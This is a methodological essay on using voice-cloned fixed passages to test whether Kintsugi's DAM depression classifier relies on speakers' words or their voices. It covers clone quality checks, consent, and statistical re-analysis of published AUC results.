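A neutral passage is a better default than an emotional one. Depression may be easier to hear when the text calls for feeling and the speaker doesn't supply it, and the jitter and shimmer results for the two groups of patients came from a task in which people told a positive story. But those were real people reacting to their own stories. A cloning system has no evidence of how a given speaker would react to sad or happy material, so it has to rely on how other people usually sound. It may give every clone much the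 same sadness and hide the differences the test is meant to detect.

Literary text is easy to describe exactly, and older books are out of copyright. Abramenko and colleagues used passages from two novels, but they point out that DAM had never been trained on synthetic speech or on the intonation of novels, which may have lowered its accuracy. The cloning system may add to the problem, because developers often train these systems on audiobooks, and a paragraph of Victorian prose could make the cloned voice sound like a professional narrator.

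A passage written like an everyday answer, such as a plain account of a weekend, would be closer to DAM's usual input. It shouldn't include written-out hesitations such as "um", though, because every clone would hesitate at the same point. This would make the speech sound more natural but give no information about the speaker.

The length of the passage should suit the classifier. DAM splits a recording into 30-second segments and, if the last one is short, fills it with silence. Abramenko and colleagues' passages are 96 and 97 words long. A clone reading 97 words at 200 words per minute finishes in 29 seconds and nearly fills one segment. At 140 words per minute it takes 42 seconds, so the second segment has about 12 seconds of speech and 18 of silence. That segment counts as much as the first, although DAM trained only on full segments. The slower clone's score therefore depends partly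 on how DAM handles silence.

Scoring only the first 30 seconds avoids the padding but reintroduces differences in wording, because the slow clone reads only 70 words in that time and the fast one reads all 97. A tester can score the clones both ways and see whether the AUC changes.

With only one passage, researchers cannot tell whether the result depends on something peculiar to it, such as a sentence the cloning system always reads oddly. Two passages allow a basic check, and four or five short ones are better if computing time permits. It helps if they differ in subject and style, since two extracts from serious novels could easily share the same problem.

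### Checking the clones

King says that the standard remedy for clones that stray from the script is to check every clone with speech recognition and discard the bad ones, but that researchers rarely report doing this. Abramenko and colleagues don't mention such a check.

The usual measure is the word error rate:

(words substituted + words left out + words added) / words in the script

A clone that stops ten words before the end of a 97-word passage, but makes no other mistakes, has an error rate of 10%. The recogniser also makes mistakes, so the limit should be above zero. On Clark and colleagues' clean English set, the recogniser's error rate was 3.5% on real recordings and 2.8% on ZONOS2's clones. Running it on recordings of real people reading the same passage would give a reasonable limit.

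An average error rate can hide the most important failures. King describes systems that skip or repeat words, stop before the end of the text, or continue past it with speech-like sounds. A recogniser may ignore babble or turn it into plausible words, so the tester should also check each clone's length and listen to the unusually short and long ones. Cut-offs can also come from a length limit in the code. The example code for CSM, which Unsloth's *CSM 1B* (2025) reproduces, limits output to ten seconds, so using it unchanged would cut off most of a 97-word passage.

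A system that continues from a reference clip has the clip's words in its context and may repeat a few of them in the clone. Three stray words in a 97-word passage add only about 3 percentage points to the error rate, so the clone would pass most limits. But if one of those words is "therapy", the clone contains the kind of clue the test is meant to remove. To catch such words, the tester can search each clone's transcript for words that occur in its reference clip but not in the passage.

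To measure likeness, testers usually compute a speaker embedding (a list of numbers representing the voice) for the clone and the original, then take the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The result needs a baseline, because people don't sound identical from one recording to the next. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether they were hearing one speaker or two. Listeners answered "different" 41% of the time when the pair was a real recording and a clone of the same person, and 31% of the time when both were real recordings of one person. The tester can get a similar baseline by computing the similarity between two real clips from each speaker.

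A clone's similarity to the original speaker only partly indicates whether the signs of depression have survived. In Polle and colleagues' clinical recordings, systems with more similar clones generally lost less accuracy (correlations of 0.77 to 0.87 across the eight systems), but on noisy television clips the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.30. The similarity score also depends on the embedding used to measure it. ZONOS2, for example, builds its speech from an ECAPA-TDNN embedding, so scoring its clones with the same type of embedding would probably inflate their scores.

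None of these checks covers delivery. For pauses, the tester can use the measures from *Investigation of Deepfake Voice Detection Using Speech Pause Patterns*, which counts short pauses (0.1 to 0.5 seconds) and long ones (0.5 seconds or more) per minute, and measures the proportion of time spent speaking. The ranking of the speakers matters more than the averages. If the people who paused most in the originals don't pause most as clones, the cloning has lost the differences in how much the speakers pause. The tester can compare pitch range, loudness and roughness in the same way.

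Because each clone is one random draw, the tester should make several per speaker with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). This matters especially for ZONOS2, whose repeated readings varied more in intonation than those of any other system Clark and colleagues compared. Random variation between readings makes a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose the AUC is 0.69 with one clone per speaker, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and 30% of the variance within each group comes from the choice of seed. Averaging the scores from five clones per speaker would raise the AUC to about 0.72. Both figures are worth reporting, because the single-clone figure is the fairer comparison with the AUC for the original speech, which usually comes from one recording per person.

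### When clones fail more often in one group

If cloning fails equally often for people with and without depression, the failures mostly add noise. A difference in failure rates between the two groups can by itself raise or lower the AUC.

Failed clones can shift the AUC of a classifier that otherwise can't tell the groups apart. Suppose the classifier always gives failed clones its highest scores, perhaps because they contain long silences. If cloning fails for 15% of the positive speakers and 5% of the negative ones, the AUC will be 0.55 instead of 0.50. In general, it moves by half the difference between the failure rates. If failed clones got the lowest scores, the AUC would be 0.45.

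Discarding the failures removes this effect but changes who is in the test. The positive speakers whose clones fail may be those with the quietest or most hesitant speech, and those who remain may be easier to mistake for healthy speakers. The tester should try new seeds before excluding a speaker, report how many speakers each group lost, and exclude the same speakers when calculating the AUC for the original recordings.

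A clone can sound like the speaker but lose signs of a disorder. In *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, Anuprabha, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025) used F5-TTS to clone the voices of people with dysarthria, a condition in which damage to the nervous system makes speech slurred or slow. The clones of moderately and severely affected speakers were easier to understand than the speakers themselves. An automatic score for how well the clones matched the originals' rhythm and intonation was 10% to 13% lower for these speakers than for healthy ones. The clones kept the speakers' timbre fairly well, so checking only whether they sounded like the same person would have missed most of these changes. A dysarthria detector trained only on clones was 49% accurate on real speech, compared with 63% for one trained on real recordings.

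The study had only eight speakers with dysarthria, which affects speech far more than depression usually does. But the cause probably extends beyond dysarthria, because a system trained mainly on fluent speech tends to produce fluent speech. If it also makes depressed speakers sound more fluent, their clones will sound more like everyone else's, and the fixed-passage test will underestimate how much the classifier relies on the voice.

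Clone quality can also depend on characteristics unrelated to illness. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026), in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, compared clones of transgender and other gender-expansive speakers with clones of a mostly cisgender group. Listeners rated likeness on a scale from 0 to 100. The gender-expansive speakers' clones averaged 40 with LinaSpeech, against 59 for the comparison group, but 75 with F5-TTS, against 68. The two groups came from different datasets, so the recordings may explain part of these differences. Automatic measures gave conflicting results for an earlier version of Zonos. The gender-expansive group scored higher with one type of speaker embedding and lower with another, and a third showed no difference.

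Any characteristic that affects clone quality and is more common among positive speakers could distort a fixed-passage test in this way. Error rates, similarity and duration are therefore worth breaking down by label, sex, age and accent. A tester who measures similarity automatically should use more than one type of embedding and have people listen to a sample of the clones.

### Consent and data protection

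A recording of a patient talking, stored with a depression score, is already sensitive. Cloning the voice also lets someone make that patient appear to say anything. Tang and Groh point out that a clone would probably pass a bank's voice check.

Polle and colleagues recruited their English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The speakers consented in writing to voice-based mental health research, and an independent ethics review approved the data collection in September 2024. Polle and colleagues call the cloning "an internal processing step" carried out with "appropriate safeguards" under Article 89 of the UK GDPR, the part of British data protection law that deals with research. They don't say what the safeguards were or whether the consent form mentioned cloning.

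This is a reasonable way to handle recordings that already exist, especially if the clones stay inside the organisation. It is weaker than asking the speakers for permission to clone their voices, because people who agree to research on their voices may not expect to be cloned. A general consent form also may not satisfy the cloning system's terms. Sesame's terms forbid using CSM to mimic real people "without their explicit consent" and state no exception for research.

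A new study can include cloning on its consent form. Participants should know what text their clones will read, whether the audio will go to another company and when the researchers will delete the clones. Few patients would want to hear their own voice describing despair, which is another reason to choose a neutral passage. If someone withdraws, the researchers have to delete the clones and speaker embeddings as well as the original recording.

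Polle and colleagues suggest that cloning could also protect privacy, because a clone can leave out the sensitive things a patient said. But a good clone still sounds like the patient, so researchers can keep the cloned audio private and publish the passage, the code and the classifier's scores to let others check their results.

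## Running the fixed-passage test: the Kintsugi experiment

DAM's developers, Abramenko and colleagues, ran the only published fixed-passage test of it. They describe the test in about a page, after their main results. They wanted to know how much of DAM's accuracy comes from acoustic signs of depression and anxiety, and how much from the words.

### The experiment and its results

The team drew 590 recordings at random from its test set of 9,810 recordings by 5,353 people. They cloned the voice in each one with Sesame TTS and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*, in which an explorer recalls toughening himself for an expedition by enduring "cold, famine, thirst, and want of sleep". They then ran DAM on the cloned speech. To see whether the result depended on the text, they repeated the experiment with a passage from *1984* about the government's four ministry buildings.

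| Speech scored | Balanced sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 70.3% | 0.79 |
| Clones reading *Frankenstein* | 61.9% | 0.69 |
| Clones reading *1984* | 61.8% | 0.67 |

At these rates, in a group of 100 positive and 100 negative speakers, DAM would misclassify about 59 from their original recordings and 76 from their clones, compared with 100 by guessing.

The team used DAM without retraining it on synthetic speech. Polle and colleagues, by contrast, trained a new classifier on clones and tested it on clones of other speakers. Their design measures how much information about depression the clones contain, whereas testing an existing model unchanged measures how much of that information the model can use, which is what someone evaluating a product needs to know. The drawback is that accuracy also falls if the model handles synthetic speech poorly.

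Abramenko and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy that words contribute "substantially" to DAM's performance, and from the remaining accuracy that the voice alone still carries a signal. They add that acoustic biomarkers by themselves are enough for "meaningful classification", which is a generous description of a screening tool that misses 38% of positive speakers and wrongly flags 38% of negative ones.

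The paper's conclusion about words contradicts its own introduction, which repeats the model card's claim that DAM extracts no semantic or lexical information. The evidence for the conclusion is also weaker than the evidence about the voice, because cloning may have damaged the voices as well as replacing the words.

### Could unfamiliar speech explain the drop?

Abramenko and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop may come from DAM's unfamiliarity with synthetic speech and with novels read aloud. A rough calculation shows how much disruption would be needed to explain the whole drop.

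To lower the AUC, the unfamiliar speech would have to scatter the scores, because shifting them all by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged. If the scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the group averages are 1.14 standard deviations apart at an AUC of 0.79 and 0.70 apart at an AUC of 0.69. For random noise alone to cause that drop, its variance would have to be about 1.6 times the scores' original variance within each group.

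Each speaker has two clones, one for each novel. If this much noise varied from clone to clone, the two clones' scores would correlate at only about 0.38 within each group. Abramenko and colleagues could check this with the scores they already have. A much higher correlation would rule out this kind of noise as the full explanation, but it wouldn't rule out a cloning system that distorted each voice in its own consistent way.

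The same scores could also test the model card's claim more directly. The *Frankenstein* passage is a first-person account of hardship, while the *1984* passage mostly describes buildings. Since Kintsugi trained part of DAM to imitate a text model, DAM might give the *Frankenstein* passage higher depression scores. The AUC wouldn't show this, but subtracting each speaker's *1984* score from their *Frankenstein* score would. A consistent difference would mean that the score responds to the words, or at least to the way the cloning system delivers them. The paper doesn't give average scores for either passage.

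### What the paper leaves out

The experiment's most serious omission is a same-words control, in which each clone repeats what its speaker originally said. Without one, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the cloning.

The paper also omits the cloning settings and other details needed to repeat the experiment. It doesn't report how much of each recording the cloning system received, whether the system also received a transcript, or how many clones the team made per speaker. It also doesn't report whether all 590 clones read the passage properly or whether the team dropped any that didn't.

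It is unclear whether the figures are for depression, anxiety or some combination, but depression is the best guess. Abramenko and colleagues refer to "depressed and non-depressed speakers" when they explain the design. DAM's AUC on the full test set was 0.788 for depression and 0.781 for anxiety, so only the depression figure rounds to 0.79.

They also don't state whether the baseline comes from the same 590 recordings. The numbers suggest that it isn't DAM's result on the full test set, where its balanced sensitivity for depression was 71.1%, compared with 70.3% in the cloning experiment. A baseline from the 590 recordings could easily differ by that much. However, 70.3% is also exactly what the team's earlier "student" model scored on the full test set, so a mix-up between models is possible. (The student's AUC was 0.779, which would round to 0.78.)

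Finally, there are no confidence intervals or significance tests. Readers can fill this gap approximately from the published numbers.

### How much of the result could be chance

Another random sample of 590 recordings would have given a somewhat different AUC. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it that needs only the AUC (A), the number of positive cases (P) and the number of negative cases (N):

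SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positive cases both score higher than one randomly chosen negative case. Q₂ is the probability that one positive case scores higher than two negative ones. Calculating them exactly requires the individual scores, but Hanley and McNeil offer approximations:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

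The approximations assume that the scores follow negative exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave much the same standard error. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* checked the formula on forty sets of results from drug-discovery software and found that it agreed closely with a method that uses all the individual scores.

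The paper doesn't give the number of positive speakers among the 590. In the full test set, the median PHQ-9 total was 8 and the mean 8.8, so fewer than half of the speakers reached the usual cut-off of 10. Assuming 40% gives 236 positive and 354 negative speakers. (Kintsugi's public *dam-dataset* has labels and DAM scores, though no audio, for 7,034 of the test recordings, so anyone can count the share in those.)

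For the *Frankenstein* clones, A is 0.69, which makes A² 0.476, Q₁ 0.527 and Q₂ 0.563. The formula becomes

SE² = [0.214 + 235 × 0.0506 + 353 × 0.0873] / (236 × 354) = 42.9 / 83,544 = 0.00051

and the standard error is the square root of this, 0.023. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.645 to 0.735. The *1984* clones have the same standard error and an interval of about 0.625 to 0.715. The baseline's standard error is 0.020, assuming it comes from 590 recordings.

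Both AUCs on the clones are too far above 0.5 to be luck. If DAM could not rank the clones, its AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.024, and even the lower result, 0.67, is seven standard errors above 0.5.

The drop from the original recordings is also too large to be luck. When two AUCs come from separate groups of people, the standard error of their difference is

√(0.020² + 0.023²) = 0.030

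The drop of 0.10 on *Frankenstein* is 3.3 times its standard error. A difference that large would occur about once in a thousand experiments if the true AUCs were equal. The interval for the drop is wide, though, from 0.04 to 0.16, so DAM may have lost anywhere from about a seventh to more than half of its advantage over chance.

This conclusion holds despite the gaps in the paper. If the baseline does come from the same 590 recordings, the two AUCs will tend to rise and fall together, which makes their difference more precise and the evidence for a drop stronger. If it comes from the full test set, its standard error is only about 0.007, and the drop is 4.2 standard errors. Even if only 20% of the speakers were positive, as might be the case for the stricter PHQ-9 cut-off of 15, the drop is 2.6 standard errors, which is still unlikely to be chance.

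The difference between the two passages' AUCs, 0.69 and 0.67, could be due to chance. If the AUCs came from separate groups of speakers, the standard error of their difference would be 0.032, which is larger than the difference itself. The same speakers' clones read both passages, so the true standard error is probably smaller, but the two AUC estimates would need a correlation of about 0.9 for the difference to be statistically significant. The balanced sensitivities, 61.9% and 61.8%, also give no reason to think one passage worked better.

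Abramenko and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that the effect is robust to changes in the text. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference between the passages runs from −0.025 to 0.065, so one passage could be noticeably harder than the other. To support a claim of similarity, researchers can use an equivalence test, which *Ready to ROC*, a tutorial, covers. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 0.05, and check whether the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Here the interval would reach 0.058, so the passages would narrowly fail the test.

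### A better analysis

These calculations are good enough for judging someone else's paper. Testers who have the individual scores can do better, because they know which scores belong to the same speaker. They also don't have to treat DAM's published AUC as a single AUC, when it is an average over several questionnaire cut-offs.

The most useful addition is a paired bootstrap. It imitates repeating the study with new speakers by resampling the speakers already in it:

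1. Draw speakers at random from the study, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some speakers will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each speaker drawn, take the scores of both the original recordings and the clones.
3. Calculate the AUC for the original recordings and for the clones, averaging over the cut-offs if the published figure does so, and subtract one from the other.
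4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval for the drop.

*How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) uses 1,000 repetitions, the software package *pROC* defaults to 2,000, and Polle and colleagues used 10,000. More repetitions make the ends of the interval steadier and add little work, because nobody has to clone or score anything again. By default, *pROC* draws the positive and negative cases separately, so that every resample has as many of each as the original data.

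The analysis is paired because it keeps each speaker's scores together. Some people are hard to classify from any recording, perhaps because they are depressed but sound cheerful. A sample with many such people will have a low AUC both before and after cloning, so subtracting one AUC from the other removes much of their effect on the difference. Hanley and McNeil made the same point in a follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), which shows how to correct the standard error of a difference when both AUCs come from the same patients.

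The bootstrap has to draw speakers, not recordings. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that ignoring the correlation between samples from one speaker makes confidence intervals too narrow. The effect would be small in Kintsugi's experiment, because a random draw of 590 from the 9,810 test recordings should contain about 16 pairs by the same person, or somewhat more if a few people made many recordings. Drawing recordings would be a serious mistake in a study with five clones per speaker, because treating 500 clones of 100 people as 500 people would make the result look far more certain than it is.

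A tester can compare the clones' AUC with chance using a permutation test, which involves shuffling the questionnaire labels among the speakers and recalculating the AUC thousands of times. All of a speaker's clones should get the same label in each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled AUCs that are at least as high as the real one. The result for DAM is already clear because its AUC is seven standard errors above chance, but the test is useful when a study has only fifty speakers or an AUC of 0.56.

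Polle and colleagues used both methods. The AUC on clones was significantly above chance in all 176 combinations of cloning system, task and type of text, and significantly below the AUC on real speech in 161 of them.

### Fixed and re-optimised thresholds

To calculate balanced sensitivity, Abramenko and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each set of recordings. This is appropriate for measuring how much information remains in the scores, but it hides any overall shift in them. Such a shift would matter to a clinic using DAM, which can't choose a new threshold every time the type of speech changes.

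Suppose the clones' AUC is 0.69 and the scores follow bell curves. A balanced threshold would give 64% sensitivity and 64% specificity. If cloning also lowered everyone's score by half a standard deviation and the threshold stayed the same, sensitivity would fall to 44% and specificity would rise to 80%. The AUC would still be 0.69, and a re-optimised threshold would still give 64% for both, even though the tool would miss more than half of the positive speakers at its original threshold.

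It therefore helps to report results at a threshold fixed in advance as well as at the re-optimised one. If accuracy is poor at the fixed threshold but much better at the re-optimised one, the main problem is a shift in the scores. If it is poor at both, the scores have lost information.

Under the thresholds Kintsugi supplies with DAM, a depression score of −0.6699 or lower means no depression, and a score above −0.2908 means severe depression. The company chose these values on its validation set to maximise the average F1 over the severity levels, so they may not balance sensitivity and specificity. A tester who wants a balanced threshold can use the code on the model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, to find one from the public validation scores and apply it to the test scores. The tester would then apply the same threshold to the clones.

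Average scores on the originals and the clones are worth reporting too. They take one line and show the direction of any shift.

### How many speakers the test needs

A drop of 0.10 is easy to detect, but smaller drops matter too. The median drop across all of Polle and colleagues' comparisons was 3.2 points, so a tester should plan to detect a drop of about 0.03.

The number of speakers depends on how closely the two AUC estimates move together, expressed as a correlation r. When one AUC comes from the original recordings and the other from clones of the same people, the variance of the difference is

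SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

Suppose the true AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.76 and 40% of speakers are positive. With n speakers, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an SE² of about 0.231/n for the original recordings and 0.256/n for the clones. If r is 0.5, the variance of the difference is

(0.231 + 0.256 − 2 × 0.5 × √(0.231 × 0.256)) / n = 0.244/n

The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level. This requires the drop to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%), so

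n = 2.80² × 0.244 / 0.03² ≈ 2,130 speakers

| Correlation between the two AUC estimates | Speakers needed to detect a drop of 0.03 | Chance of detecting it with 590 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2,130 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 850 | 64% |

These numbers fit with those in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a starting AUC of 0.80 and equal numbers of positive and negative cases. With a correlation of 0.5, a study would need 4,184 people in total to detect an AUC difference of 0.02 and 1,034 to detect a difference of 0.04. With a correlation of 0.8, the totals fall to 1,818 and 450.

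The correlation between the two AUCs is hard to guess in advance, and it changes the required sample size more than threefold. A pilot with 100 or 200 speakers would give a rough estimate, because the paired bootstrap produces both AUCs in every resample and the tester can correlate them. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper has a table of sample sizes, but it is for studies with different people in each condition, so its sample sizes would be too large here.

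The formula covers only a single cut-off. For a measure like DAM's average, a tester can simulate the study instead, as *Ready to ROC* recommends. The tester generates about a thousand artificial datasets with the expected AUCs and correlation, analyses each as planned, and counts how often the analysis detects the drop. If it does so in 600 out of 1,000, the study has a 60% chance of detecting the drop and needs more speakers.

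Kintsugi's experiment, with 590 speakers, was large enough to detect the drop it found but would probably have missed a drop of 0.03. If a company ran a test of this size on a model whose true drop was 0.03, it would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no significant drop (assuming a correlation of 0.5), and might then announce that the words made no difference.

To show that fixing the words barely lowers performance, a classifier's maker has to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop is below a threshold such as 0.03. If there is truly no drop and the correlation is 0.5, a study needs about 1,590 speakers for an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Kintsugi had enough speakers, with 5,353 in its test set. Using one recording from each would have reduced the standard error for the *Frankenstein* clones from 0.023 to below 0.008,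 and would have required generating roughly 60 hours of synthetic speech per passage.

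## Separating the loss from cloning and the loss from fixing the words

DAM's AUC fell by 0.10 when clones read *Frankenstein*, probably not by chance. At least three things could have caused the drop. The cloning may have removed signs of depression from the voices. The set passage replaced the speakers' own words, which helped to predict the labels. Synthetic speech and a novel read aloud were also unfamiliar material for DAM. Only the loss of the speakers' words is relevant to whether DAM relies on what people say, so a tester needs to measure the other losses and subtract them.

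### The same-words control

To run a same-words control, the tester transcribes the reference recording, has the cloning system speak that transcript, and scores the result alongside the original recordings and the fixed-passage clones. Suppose a classifier's AUC is 0.79 on the originals, 0.76 on the same-words clones and 0.69 on the fixed-passage clones. The originals and the same-words clones have the same words, so the 0.03 drop between them comes from cloning. The further 0.07 drop comes from changing the text.

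Each figure still combines two effects. The 0.03 loss from cloning includes real damage to the voices and any difficulty the classifier has with synthetic sound. The 0.07 loss from fixing the words includes the effect of removing informative words and any difficulty the classifier has with literary prose.

The control also tends to make the cloning look better than it will be on a set passage. In the control, the system generates the same words as the reference recording, so any delivery it copies will fit the text. If a speaker hesitated before the words "my mother", a clone repeating the sentence may hesitate there too, but that hesitation would have no natural place in a passage about four ministry buildings. Some of the 0.07 may therefore be a loss from cloning that appears only when the text doesn't match the reference.

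A tester can check for this by taking the words from a different part of the same person's speech. Most of Kintsugi's recordings are long enough to use the first half as the reference and have the clone speak the transcript of the second half. The words would still be the speaker's own, but the system could no longer copy how the speaker said them.

### What eight cloning systems preserved

Polle and colleagues, most of whom work at the British company thymia, tested eight open cloning systems on five tasks. Four (recognising emotion, sentiment, sarcasm and accent) used public recordings. The fifth, detecting depression and anxiety, used thymia's own recordings, with about 10,000 speakers for each of three activities: reading a paragraph aloud, answering a question about their mood, and answering one about their weekend. Each system made two clones of every voice, a same-words clone that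 repeated the transcript and a fixed-passage clone that read the same passage as everyone else's. For each set of clones, Polle and colleagues trained a logistic regression on WavLM features from four-fifths of the speakers and tested it on the rest, rotating until every speaker had been in the test group.

They did the same with the real recordings to get a baseline. To compare tasks with different baselines, they calculated a preservation score, the share of above-chance AUC that remains:

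preservation score = (AUC on clones − 0.5) / (AUC on real speech − 0.5)

If AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.74, the preservation score is (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.80 − 0.5), or 0.8. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the classifier performs at chance. The score is unreliable when the baseline AUC is close to chance, because the denominator is then small. In the sarcasm task, which had only 690 clips, real speech reached an AUC of 0.661 and one system's same-words clones reached 0.690, for a preservation score of 1.18. That difference could easily have arisen by chance.

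Across the whole study, the median preservation score was 0.90 for same-words clones and 0.75 for fixed-passage clones. For depression and anxiety, the results depended heavily on what people were doing when recorded. The table gives medians across the eight systems.

| Original recording | AUC lost, same words | Preservation score | AUC lost, set passage | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
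| Answer to the mood question | 1.5 points | 0.95 | 10.4 points | 0.66 |
| Paragraph reading | about 2.1 points | about 0.89 | about 2.1 points | about 0.89 |

These medians can be used to estimate the AUCs. If losing 10.4 points leaves 66% of the above-chance AUC, the AUC for real mood answers was about 30 points above chance, or roughly 0.80, and it fell to about 0.70 when the clones read the set passage instead. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for real people all reading the same paragraph. The two fixed-text AUCs are therefore about equal, as one would expect if the words accounted for most of the difference between 0.80 and 0.70.

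Same-words cloning did less harm to the mood answers (0.95) than to the paragraph readings (0.89), probably because a clone can repeat the words correctly even if it copies the voice badly. The words of a mood answer are informative, so much of the signal survives cloning. In a paragraph reading, only the voice and delivery can separate the speakers, so the paragraph figure is the better guide to how much of the voice's own signal survives.

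*Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. It compares five ways of disguising the speakers in clinical recordings, with a new classifier trained on each version. One method discards the original voice and synthesises speech from the transcript in someone else's voice. Disguising the speakers generally had a fairly small effect on accuracy in the mental-health tasks. But the transcript method significantly reduced accuracy on a set of Italian recordings in which everyone, depressed or not, had read the same Aesop fable, so the transcripts could contain almost no information about who was depressed.

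### Does a mismatched text do its own damage?

Polle and colleagues conclude that cloning systems transfer accents less faithfully when the new text differs from the reference. The median preservation score for accent was 0.95 when clones repeated the original sentences and 0.76 when they read the set passage. Losing informative words is a poor explanation for the drop, because people's accents have little to do with which sentences they read. The same could be true of signs of depression, in which case the words would account for less than the full 10.4 points.

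The paragraph readings can't separate the two losses, because Polle and colleagues took their set passage from the paragraph that participants had read, so the text matched the reference in both conditions.

The answers about the weekend are a better check, because the clones had to read text unlike the reference. Polle and colleagues left these answers out of their main figure because the results "closely mirror" those for paragraph reading. If that holds for the fixed-passage clones, mismatched text does little to weaken the signs of depression, and the words explain most of the drop for mood answers. It would also mean that the words people used when talking about a neutral subject gave the classifier little information. Without separate numbers for the weekend answers, it is hard to know how strongly they support these conclusions.

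### From English into Japanese

Polle and colleagues also used cloning to convert English depression data into Japanese. A language model translated the transcripts, and four of the systems generated speech from the translations in the original speakers' voices. They trained classifiers on these clones and tested them on real recordings of Japanese speakers.

A classifier trained on the original recordings of 10,000 English speakers reached an AUC of 0.593 for depression in Japanese. Classifiers trained on the Japanese clones reached 0.614 to 0.626. The translated words could have helped, but the clones also improved results on paragraph readings, where everyone says the same thing (0.604 to 0.617, against 0.594). The gains for anxiety were similar or slightly larger.

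These gains are small, but they help address a concern about the rest of the study. A classifier trained and tested only on clones could succeed by learning a quirk of the cloning system that happens to correlate with the labels. Such a quirk would not improve results on real Japanese speech, so the clones must have carried some information about depression.

### Choosing a system

The best cloning system for repeating someone's words may not be the best for a fixed-passage test. The table shows mean AUCs across the public tasks, calculated from Polle and colleagues' results. Real speech averaged 0.785, or 0.741 without the accent task.

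| System | Same words | Set passage | Set passage, without accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2-TTS | 0.768 | 0.714 | 0.680 |
| OpenAudio S1-mini | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.654 |
| MaskGCT | 0.763 | 0.719 | 0.680 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.759 | 0.706 | 0.678 |
| F5-TTS | 0.759 | 0.698 | 0.663 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.754 | 0.710 | 0.679 |
| Zonos | 0.740 | 0.712 | 0.642 |
| XTTS v2 | 0.736 | 0.694 | 0.648 |

When the text changes, OpenAudio drops from second place to last, and Zonos rises from seventh to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.24. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, since less than 0.03 separates the best and worst systems on the set passage. MaskGCT and E2-TTS rank near the top with either text, so they are reasonable first choices, though a tester should still check them on the recordings they plan to use.

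Zonos ranks third because of a single strange result. When its clones read the set passage, the classifier recognised their accents with an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.957 for real speech and between 0.82 and 0.88 for the other seven systems. Without the accent task, Zonos comes last. Zyphra's *Beta Release of Zonos-v0.1* describes a system that works from a phonetic spelling of the text and a speaker embedding, but nothing in it explains the high accent score.

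A clone can't contain more information about its speaker than the recording it came from, so Zonos must have made the accents easier for a simple classifier to tell apart, perhaps by exaggerating them. A preservation score therefore measures how much a particular classifier can extract, which can go up even when information has been lost. A cloning system that exaggerated the differences between men's and women's voices could likewise raise the AUC for anxiety without preserving anything specific to anxiety.

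Choosing a system by the similarity between the clone and the speaker needs no labels, but the correlations Polle and colleagues found between similarity and preservation each rest on only eight systems. The correlation of 0.77 for one set of clinical recordings has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.96, and the correlation of 0.18 for one set of television clips has an interval from −0.60 to 0.79. The intervals overlap so much that similarity might predict preservation about equally well in both sets. Polle and colleagues' clinical plot also covers only same-words clones, so it can't show whether similarity predicts what is preserved when clones read a set passage.

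Similarity scores may also miss some signs of depression. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tried to predict features of a voice from the speaker embeddings used to compute these scores. The embeddings contained much information about average pitch and voice quality but little about speaking rate or how much the pitch varied. A system could therefore copy a depressed speaker's timbre, speed up the delivery, and still get a high score.

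Similarity scores can also depend on things other than the voice, such as the length of the recording. Carbonneau and colleagues divided each speaker's recordings into two groups and tested whether the groups could be distinguished using the embeddings. With random groups the error rate was about 50%, as it should be. When the recordings were divided into shorter and longer ones, it fell to between 30% and 39%, depending on the embedding. A ten-second reference and a 40-second reading may therefore look like different people partly because their lengths differ. Same-words clones are about as long as the originals, so they give a fairer similarity score.

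### Retrained and unchanged classifiers

The most important difference between the two studies is that Polle and colleagues trained a new classifier for each set of clones, whereas Abramenko and colleagues used DAM unchanged.

A classifier trained on real speech might learn to use only the words, even though its encoder also captures a flat, slow voice. If every clone reads the same passage, the unchanged classifier gives them all the same score, and its AUC is 0.5. If a researcher instead trains a new classifier on these clones, it can use only the voice, because the words no longer differ between speakers, and its AUC might reach 0.70. Both tests use the same clones and encoder, but only the first shows that the original classifier did not use the voice.

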